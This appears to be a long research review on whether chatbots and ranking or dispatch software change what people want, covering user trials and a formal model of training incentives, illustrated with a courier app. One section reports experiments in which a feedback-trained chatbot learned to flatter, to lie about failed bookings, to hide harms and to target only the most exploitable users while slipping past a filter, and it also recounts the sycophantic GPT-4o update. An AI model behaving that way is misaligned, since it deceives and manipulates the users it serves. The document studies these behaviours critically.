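In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

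After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the detached ones (negative λ). By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had slowly tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the detached ones. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful. People liked the moderate dose of 0.5 best, and the full dose put some of them off.

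Every Friday, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, and slightly faster for the more relationship-seeking ones. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

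### How wanting can grow while liking falls

Kirk and colleagues explain these results with a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the pull to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge. A man might reach for his phone whenever he has a spare moment, even though he enjoys it less than he did a year ago. Repetition has dulled the pleasure, but spare moments now prompt him to pick up the phone.

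Suppose a woman rates her chats with an AI at 80 in the first week and 70 in the fourth, while her sadness when a chat ends rises from 30 to 45. A company that asked her to rate each chat would conclude that she was losing interest. If it only counted how often she came back, it might conclude that she liked the product more and more.

Wanting in this sense means feeling drawn to something, whereas a want as defined earlier depends on what someone would choose. The woman could feel drawn to the app every evening and still choose to delete it.

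From changes in each person's ratings, the researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder about stopping. The main analysis counted any fall in liking combined with any rise in sadness, however slight. Another 45% liked the chatbot more and also grew sadder about stopping, as we would expect if they simply enjoyed it. Relationship-seeking AI increased the share of people showing the dependency pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one extra case for every 23 users, so most of the 23% would probably have shown it with a detached chatbot too.

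The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to the end of a routine or of a paid study. To measure behaviour as well as self-reports, the researchers let participants spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. But on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the detached ones.

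After a month, people who used relationship-seeking AI did not have detectably better emotional or social health than people who used detached AI. If people increasingly want something that does them no measurable good, their wanting it is poor evidence that they are better off with it.

Kirk and colleagues infer that short-term ratings, like those developers typically use to train AI, overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. In their trial, the relationship-seeking chatbots' lead fell from 11 points at the start to 4 after twenty sessions. The early ratings therefore overstated the size of the lead, but the same chatbots were still ahead at the end. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared about 11 sessions after the trial ended.

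### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

People who would rather talk to a human often end up talking to an AI because nobody else is available. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested what this does to their later choices. In two experiments, they asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their answer. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive.

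Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The assignment was not perfectly random, because the system moved people to the AI group if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes. It is reassuring, then, that the difference appeared both among people who had originally asked for an AI and among those who had asked for a human.

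The gap of almost 25 points looks like a swing towards AI, but most of it came from the people who had talked to a human. The paper's counts of who chose what show this:

| Group | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI | 68% | 70% |
| Talked to a human | 62% | 46% |

These changes are only a rough guide because the two questions were worded differently and there was no control group without a conversation. Still, meeting a sympathetic stranger seems to have moved people towards humans more than meeting a sympathetic AI moved them towards AI.

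Updated beliefs could explain both movements. Before the chat, participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI but also more judgemental. Those who then talked to the AI rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher on a 7-point scale than they had expected, a large change (0.91 standard deviations). Those who talked to a human found their listener about 1.2 points less judgemental than they had expected. A participant could have wanted a kind, non-judgemental listener all along and switched because she had learned who could provide one.

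### Talking to ChatGPT every day

Five minutes may be too short to change what people want, so Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers gave some participants personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a human.

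| Topics | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, which would raise a 20% chance to about 43%. In the open-ended group, the odds were 2.25 times as high. The average shift towards AI across everyone in the trial was small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

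According to the paper's summary, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal, but the results from the open-ended group make this less clear. The researchers' software classed 43% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, and only about 10% in the open-ended group. Yet the share of people choosing AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group. A little personal talk may be enough to shift preferences, or people may warm to a chatbot when they can choose the subject.

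The groups also differed more at the start than we would expect from random assignment. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than half met the conditions for the final analysis, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. No group went without AI, so the trial can't show how people's preferences would have changed over that month without ChatGPT.

Daily use alone doesn't explain the personal group's greater willingness to confide in ChatGPT, because the non-personal group also used it every day for a month and didn't become more willing. But the non-personal group had little chance to learn how ChatGPT responds to personal problems, so the result fits both a change in beliefs about the chatbot and a change in what people want. The study could have separated the two by giving everyone a personal conversation with ChatGPT on the last day, before the final question.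 If the groups then gave the same answers, the personal group had only known more about ChatGPT. Any remaining gap would mean that a month of confiding in an AI has an effect that a single good conversation doesn't.

### A higher bar for friends

Some chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they readily affirm what the user thinks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

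People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family rather than to AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a 7-point scale, among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

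The drop in satisfaction seems to reflect a change in expectations. People's standard for feeling understood may have risen because a chatbot met it so easily. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

But the friendships themselves may have got worse. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused, and people who acted on it might well have had a less pleasant week with their friends. The researchers found that one conversation didn't make people blame others more, but three weeks of advice could. Nobody measured the benchmark directly, for instance by having participants rate the same recorded conversation between friends at the start and end of the study.

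Expectations may also carry over from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a plain chatbot once a week. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. This is much weaker evidence than the trials provide, because participants were not randomly assigned and their views may have changed because they were getting to know the new chatbot.

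### What remembering the user adds

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot changes people's preferences more when it has information about them. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had access to their earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about them.

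Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, or how much they regretted what they had shared. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a memory likewise had no detectable effect on liking or wellbeing.

Across all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful. By the end, they were also more willing to say that seeking friendship from a chatbot is acceptable. People became less comfortable asking humans for advice if their chatbot had a memory or had no information about them, but not if it had their questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a bank of facts feels more machine-like, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a friend.

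These changes over time are harder to interpret than the comparisons between versions, because every participant used a chatbot. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might by itself make people a little warier of asking others for advice.

### How long the effects last

Most of these trials measured preferences on the last day or soon after, so they don't show whether the changes last. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up of 114 people a year after a five-week experiment. Some had used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about stress, personal struggles and similar subjects, while the others had used AI as they normally would.

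A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, attitudes to AI, dependence on it or problematic use (use that people struggle to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives). Problematic use was rare in both groups. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

The groups were small, though, and differences of up to 0.43 standard deviations didn't reach significance, so the study could easily have missed effects as small as those in the sycophancy trial. Everyone was also free to use AI during the year. The two groups could have ended up alike because five weeks of emotional chats had no lasting effect, or because the comparison group took up the same habits on its own.

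People who were more motivated to use AI at the end of the experiment reported more problematic use a year later, especially if they used AI to manage their feelings. But their motivation wasn't randomly assigned, and they may already have tended to use technology to escape from their problems.

Researchers can also study lasting change by taking the AI away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as recipes.

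Some participants went back to asking people for help when they no longer had AI, so they had evidently not lost the desire or the ability to do so. They had been asking AI because it was available, and a change in their options explains their behaviour better than a change in what they wanted. However, everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results are little evidence about people who would have refused.

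### Would people approve of the change?

None of these trials reports asking participants whether they were glad their preferences had changed. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Their choice doesn't show that they approved of the chatbot's effect on their expectations, because after three short exchanges with each one they couldn't know that weeks of such conversations might leave them less satisfied with their friends.

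The study by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a test, because its participants had recently lived both with and without AI. Two weeks after the block ended, those who had spent two weeks without AI reported using it less than the other group did. This might mean that, on reflection, they preferred a life with less AI. But ChatGPT records, which 326 people shared, showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Participants may have wanted to cut down and failed, or they may have reported what they thought the researchers expected.

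### What applies to work

The trials make it more plausible that management software changes workers. They randomly assigned people to different chatbots, and within a few weeks the groups differed in whom they would confide in, how satisfied they were with their friends, and whether they expected to seek AI companionship. Most of these differences were small, and many could reflect new beliefs or expectations rather than changed preferences.

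The split between liking and wanting is another reason not to treat continued use as approval. Cameron's hostile drivers kept driving for the money. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues earned only a study fee, yet many grew sadder about stopping as they enjoyed the chatbot less. A driver could both need the fares and feel drawn to an app he no longer enjoys.

The chatbots affected people through conversation, and people's responses depended largely on feeling understood. A delivery app that sets fees and imposes penalties does little to make couriers feel understood, so the size of the chatbots' effects can't be used to predict the size of the app's. For example, we can't estimate how far the lowest fee a courier will accept will fall from a 6-point rise in sadness about losing a chatbot.

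How easily people can leave also matters. Trial participants could quit and lose only a modest payment. They also kept their friends and families throughout, so the trials couldn't test whether people stop wanting something once they can no longer have it. At work, leaving is harder, and people have to keep dealing with software they dislike. That could change their preferences in ways no chatbot trial would detect, but it could also produce obedience that only looks like a change in preferences.

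When Zhao and colleagues blocked AI, their participants could still turn to other people, such as a relative who could give them a recipe. The results may not apply to people who have lost the human alternative, such as a courier whose company has dismissed its dispatchers.

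## Why might training on preferences reward changing them?

In the trials of AI assistants, researchers decided how friendly or sycophantic each chatbot would be. A developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings doesn't make that decision, but may still end up with a friendly or sycophantic chatbot. A chatbot can earn higher ratings either by serving the preferences people already have or by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy, and a training method that counts only the ratings rewards both in the same way.

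In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when training rewards an AI system for changing people's preferences.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually model a system that makes repeated choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and the system receives a reward. Training looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total reward. When the reward represents a person's preferences, the standard version assumes that the person would rate the same event the same way at the start and at the end.

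Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their version has five ingredients, shown here with a courier's app as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The state of the outside world | The jobs waiting, the weather, whether the café is hiring |
| θ | The person's "cognitive state", meaning anything in her that affects her ratings | Her tastes, mood, beliefs and idea of normal pay |
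| a | The system's action | Offering her a £4 job |
| T | The probability of each possible next s and θ, given the current s, θ and a | The chance that one more £4 offer lowers her idea of normal pay |
| R(s, a, s′; θ) | How a person in state θ rates the step from s to s′ | How she feels about the £4 offer |

The important change is in T, because the system's action now affects the person as well as the world.

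θ covers much more than wants. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief shouldn't really count as a change of preference, but they leave beliefs in θ because current methods of learning preferences can't reliably separate the two. Of the four histories behind the courier's £4 job, new wants, lower expectations and better knowledge would all change θ. Only the loss of her alternatives would change s. A proof that a system gains by changing θ is therefore not yet a proof that it gains by changing what people want.

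To define influence, the model needs a no-system baseline. Carroll and colleagues imagine a policy that always does nothing and ask how θ would develop under it. Since chance plays a part, the answer is a set of possible paths, each with a probability. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under inaction)

A way of scoring the system creates an incentive to influence if every policy with the highest expected score influences the person.

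Carroll and colleagues define "incentive" unusually broadly. If a developer rewarded a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happened to change people, the definition would count that as an incentive to influence them. Some earlier definitions count only cases where changing the person helps to raise the score, but Carroll and colleagues include side effects because these can also be harmful.

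### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. He rates the system's actions very differently in the two states:

| | Bob as he normally is | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| System shows conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
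| System does nothing | +10 | −100 |

The total adds up Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at that moment. He is still his normal self at the first push and hates it, but by every later push he wants more.

| Steps | Total if the system keeps pushing | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Over n steps, pushing every time earns 100n − 200 and inaction earns 10n, so pushing earns more if there are at least three steps. If the system leaves Bob alone for one step and then pushes twice, it earns 10 − 100 + 100 = 10, compared with 100 for pushing all three times. The normal Bob would have given those three pushes a total of −300, but he rated only the first, because it changed his preferences.

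If the normal Bob knew what was coming, he could perhaps object more strongly, rating the first push at −1,000 so that a three-step campaign would no longer raise the total rating. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and each would keep trying to outweigh the other. They also doubt that ratings from two such different states of mind are on the same scale, which they must be for their sum to be meaningful.

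A second example in the paper's appendix shows how much that scale matters. A person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for a push. After a push, she gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for another push. In both states, she prefers being left alone by 5 points. Yet over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10 points, while pushing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. The second total is higher only because the push raises the scores she gives afterward.

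An incentive to influence someone can be benign. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's figures for a fitness app that nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She resents the nudge until she has more energy, and then she is glad of it. Many people would want the app to nudge her, even though the arithmetic is the same.

### Two ways to add up the ratings

Bob's totals use what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, which rates each moment by the preferences held at that moment:

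total = the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all steps t

Final reward replaces θₜ with θₙ, the person's state at the end, so it scores every earlier step by her final preferences. This makes influence score higher than inaction even sooner. A single push turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who rates that push +100, compared with +10 for inaction. Three pushes total 300. The normal Bob's objections never enter the total because Bob no longer has those preferences at the end.

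Each rule has an advantage. Real-time reward reflects the views of the person living through each moment, and final reward lets people judge with hindsight, when they may know better. The paper compares eight such rules, including some meant to prevent unwanted influence.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing real-time reward. They are usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, and each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. But Carroll and colleagues note that most recommenders in use when they wrote optimized only one step ahead, choosing the item with the best predicted immediate result.

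Even a system that chooses one item at a time can end up planning ahead, depending on what it predicts. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys a system like this and retrains it on records of what users do, the system reaches the same policy as it would by planning over the whole session, provided its predictions are accurate enough. Real platforms meet that condition only roughly, because predictions are noisy, audiences change, and companies filter and reorder the results for variety.

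RLHF is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading all of it, in whatever state of mind it has left her. A flattering first sentence could improve her opinion of everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues admit that this token-by-token view stretches the idea of preference change, because it treats every extra token as able to change what the rater prefers. The view also assumes that each rater starts every answer unaffected by earlier ones. If a whole reply is one step, ordinary RLHF optimizes only one step ahead, because it rewards the chatbot for the rating of its next reply and not for how that reply affects later ones.

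*Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarises the model in a similar way: RLHF gives priority to later or retrospective judgements, and recommenders to immediate engagement.

RLHF also usually trains chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, not of the people who later use them. Any incentive is therefore to sway the raters, and users get whatever habits the chatbot picked up from that. When developers train on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the rater and the user are the same person, as in Bob's case.

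All these comparisons are idealised because they assume that the system can work out a person's state from its records, that everyone changes in the same way, and that training covers every kind of person. A real reward model blends the judgements of many people at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to reward influence too, unless it happens to balance people's conflicting preferences correctly.

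### What a longer or shorter horizon does

The number of steps over which training adds up the score is called the horizon. In Bob's case, pushing gives a higher total score with a horizon of three steps but not with a horizon of two. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in settings with a finite number of situations, no element of chance, and a person who can change once, permanently, from one set of preferences to another. If the system can get a higher average rating from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person's preferences.

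Training can reward changing a person's preferences because the system takes the loss once but gains at every later step. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the pushing stops, but his figures illustrate the reason. After one push, the system is 110 points behind where inaction would have left it (−100 instead of +10). Each further push gains it 90 points relative to inaction. If Bob hated the first push so much that he rated it at −9,000, the system would still come out ahead after 101 further pushes.

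That seems to be a reason to use short horizons, and they do rule out some kinds of influence, since a change that takes ten steps to bring about can't raise a score that covers only five. But short horizons also leave out later harms. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news today, but it makes the user distrust the site's recommendations from then on.

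Suppose a site scores 8 points for showing a trusting user clickbait and 6 for showing her news. Clickbait disillusions her, and after that the site scores only 2 whatever it shows. A system with a one-step horizon picks clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait scores 8 + 2 = 10, while showing news twice scores 12. The one-step system changes the user for the worse because its score leaves out the later effect of her lost trust.

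YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can reward other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of getting users addicted, which takes longer than one click and is rewarded later.

Influence can also beat inaction at medium horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In another of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. It beats inaction only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. A developer who lengthened the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence that a horizon of 20 would remove.

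### A dispatch system scored on acceptances

Suppose a delivery firm pays either £4 or £6 a job and lets software decide which courier gets which offer. The firm trains the software to maximise the number of offers couriers accept. Every courier accepts the £6 jobs, so the number accepted depends only on who gets the £4 offers.

One courier gets 20 offers a week at £4. When she also gets some £6 jobs, the £4 ones look poor by comparison and she accepts 6 of the 20. If the software sends all the £6 jobs to other people, she is annoyed and accepts only 2 in the first week. From the second week on, £4 seems normal and she accepts 9.

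| Weeks | £4 jobs accepted if she also gets £6 jobs | £4 jobs accepted if she gets only £4 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |

Over three weeks, the software scores higher by keeping the good jobs from the courier. Nobody at the firm has to intend this, and the software doesn't need to represent what she expects to earn. It only has to try both patterns on enough couriers and keep the one that produced more acceptances. Her preferences may not have changed, since she would still take £6 over £4 given the choice.

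If the firm scored the software week by week, this incentive would vanish, because 2 is less than 6. But the software might then repeat the clickbait problem by learning to label poor jobs "great match", which could win a few extra acceptances before couriers stopped believing the label. If the firm instead asked couriers in December to rate the whole year's offers and trained the software on their answers, it would be using final reward. A courier who had got used to £4 could easily give a better rating than one who still expected £6.

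The right no-system baseline is less clear. A recommender could in principle show a user nothing, but somebody has to assign deliveries. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction can be hard to define, and in the clickbait example they treat ordinary news as the default but call the choice somewhat arbitrary. For the courier, the baseline might be a human dispatcher, a lottery, or a rule that the nearest courier gets the job. If the dispatcher would have saved the £6 jobs for his friends, the courier's expectations might have fallen just as far without the software. In that case the software hasn't influenced her relative to the dispatcher, but it has relative to a lottery.

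### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces this kind of behaviour. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users, in most cases the same Llama model. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down.

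They designed four settings in which users would sometimes reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge they already had | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Replies that didn't mention the error | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
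| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The chatbot's later replies, if they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most settings. Within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar behaviour.

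The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that they no longer rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users still rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. This would barely change an average over all users. After training, the models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

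Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which the second model was less likely to flag.

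These settings differ in how much they involve preference change. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly told people what they already wanted to hear. In the booking setting, it gave them a false belief. The advice setting is the closest to Bob's case, because users began undecided, the chatbot affected what they did, and their experience then raised their ratings of its next replies. But the researchers programmed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice and reward the chatbot afterwards, a setup they call unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find a way to raise ratings by influencing users if one exists, but it can't show how often real people would respond like the simulated users.

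Williams and colleagues did not study real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot could be unethical. They point to a study by Wen and others in which human raters judged a model's answers to factual and coding questions. RLHF made the model better at convincing the raters that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update and a test with real users

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

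The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

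The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. If the flaw is that people reward flattery, asking them whether they like the flattering version won't reveal it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, that is a longer horizon. It should help with flattery that people soon tire of, as it does with clickbait. It would do less about flattery that people come to depend on, because their long-term ratings might stay high.

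The episode is good evidence that real feedback can reward sycophancy. It provides little evidence about preference change, because the update was available for only a few days and OpenAI didn't report measuring what users wanted before and after it.

The following month, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reported a more controlled test, in which chatbots were trained to earn the "Love" reactions that users can leave on a message. The researchers randomly assigned real users to an ordinary version, a version trained moderately for Love reactions, or one trained aggressively for them, with at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version earned Love reactions at a rate 9.7% higher than the ordinary one, and the aggressive version 28% higher. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a goodbye.

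The higher rates could mean that people liked the new replies more, or that weeks with an affectionate chatbot had made them freer with their reactions, like the generous marker in Carroll and colleagues' example. The researchers could find out by moving everyone to the ordinary version afterwards. If people who had used the aggressive version still left more Love reactions than the others, the training would have changed the users too.

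### Would real training find these strategies?

The mathematics describes the best possible policy, which real training rarely finds. Bob's first push loses 100 points. A system that learns by trying small variations and keeping whatever scores well would probably try a push, get a terrible rating and stop pushing. To learn that pushing leads to higher ratings later, it would have to keep pushing despite the bad start and then trace the later gains back to the early pushes, even though ratings also rise and fall for other reasons.

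Williams and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Because their method relies on chance to produce new behaviour, they say it was "not a given" that their chatbot would learn to exploit users, even when every user was exploitable. It did learn to exploit them, but in settings where the reward came within one or two turns. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether recommenders in actual use discover harmful long-term strategies.

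There is decent evidence that training produces influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery or a lie about a booking. The case is still mostly theoretical for slow influence, where a system must get worse ratings now to change the person later. The dispatch system that withholds good jobs for a week before getting any benefit is an example of slow influence.

However, companies also search for a better score when they test several versions of a product and keep the one that does best. If a delivery firm compared two dispatch systems over six months and kept the one with more acceptances, it could end up choosing the one that had lowered couriers' expectations, even if neither system accounted for effects more than a minute ahead. This search is much cruder than training because a firm can run only so many six-month comparisons. But the firm doesn't have to trace the gain back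 to any particular offer, and it could still choose a system that did badly in its first week.

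## Which of a person's changing preferences should AI serve?

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what Alice wants now, while helping would override the instruction she gave earlier because she expected to be tempted.

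The choice is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. In a second version of the story, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet and approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

Both real-time reward and final reward can favour the soothing assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare them with six alternatives. One is to plan only a single step ahead, which leads to the clickbait problem. The other five are:

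| Rule | How it judges what the system does |
|---|---|
| Initial preferences | By the preferences the person had at the start |
| Natural preferences | At each step, by the preferences she would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing |
| Ban on influence | By her preferences at each moment, but the system may not change how those preferences develop |
| Privileged preferences | By one set of preferences that the designers have chosen as the right one |
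| Unanimity | The system may act only if every set of preferences she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction |

Suppose a courier works in a town where one app handles all the deliveries, so her job wouldn't exist without it. When she joined, she wanted fixed shifts and wouldn't ride for less than £5. Two years later, she accepts £4 and would hate to go back to fixed shifts. Assume for now that the app is designed to serve her rather than the firm.

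### Preferences from the first day

If the app is scored by the courier's first-day preferences, it seems to gain nothing by changing them. It would keep offering her £5, but it would put her back on fixed shifts and keep her there however much she objected. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

The "first day" is the day the developers measure a person's preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on that day, the best policy under this rule is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he stopped believing them by chance, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Measuring again every year might not help, because if the system had kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he might ask to remain one.

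This rule can even reward a system for changing the preferences it is supposed to preserve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him, and should according to his present preferences. But once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because its score still depends only on his original ambition.

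### Preferences without the system

People's preferences also change without AI, so the natural-preferences rule uses an estimate of how they would have changed without it. If there was a 70% chance that the courier would have come to prefer flexible hours by now, the rule gives that preference a weight of 0.7 and her old preference for fixed shifts a weight of 0.3.

But without the app she would have had no delivery job. She might have spent the two years looking for work and become desperate enough to ride for £3, so the app would be serving the preferences of a discouraged job-seeker. The rule also excludes any improvement that only the system could bring about, such as a taste for mathematics that a pupil gets from an AI tutor. And it doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still scores well by pushing him into a life he hates.

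Banning influence altogether would keep Derek from becoming a poet. Under the ban, the system tries to earn the highest real-time reward, but every path his preferences might take must be as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy the ban allows is to do nothing.

The app could comply with the ban only by never hiring the courier, because any job changes the person who does it. She learns the streets, gets used to an income and makes plans that depend on it. Since the formal model counts beliefs as part of her state of mind, even telling her accurately what a job pays would break the ban.

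### Choosing the right preferences

Designers could instead pick one set of preferences for the system to always serve. They might correct a person's choices for known biases, or aim for what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose well, but say choosing well is hard in complex settings. The system can also lead people away from the chosen preferences, as it does if the designers prioritize Derek's ambition.

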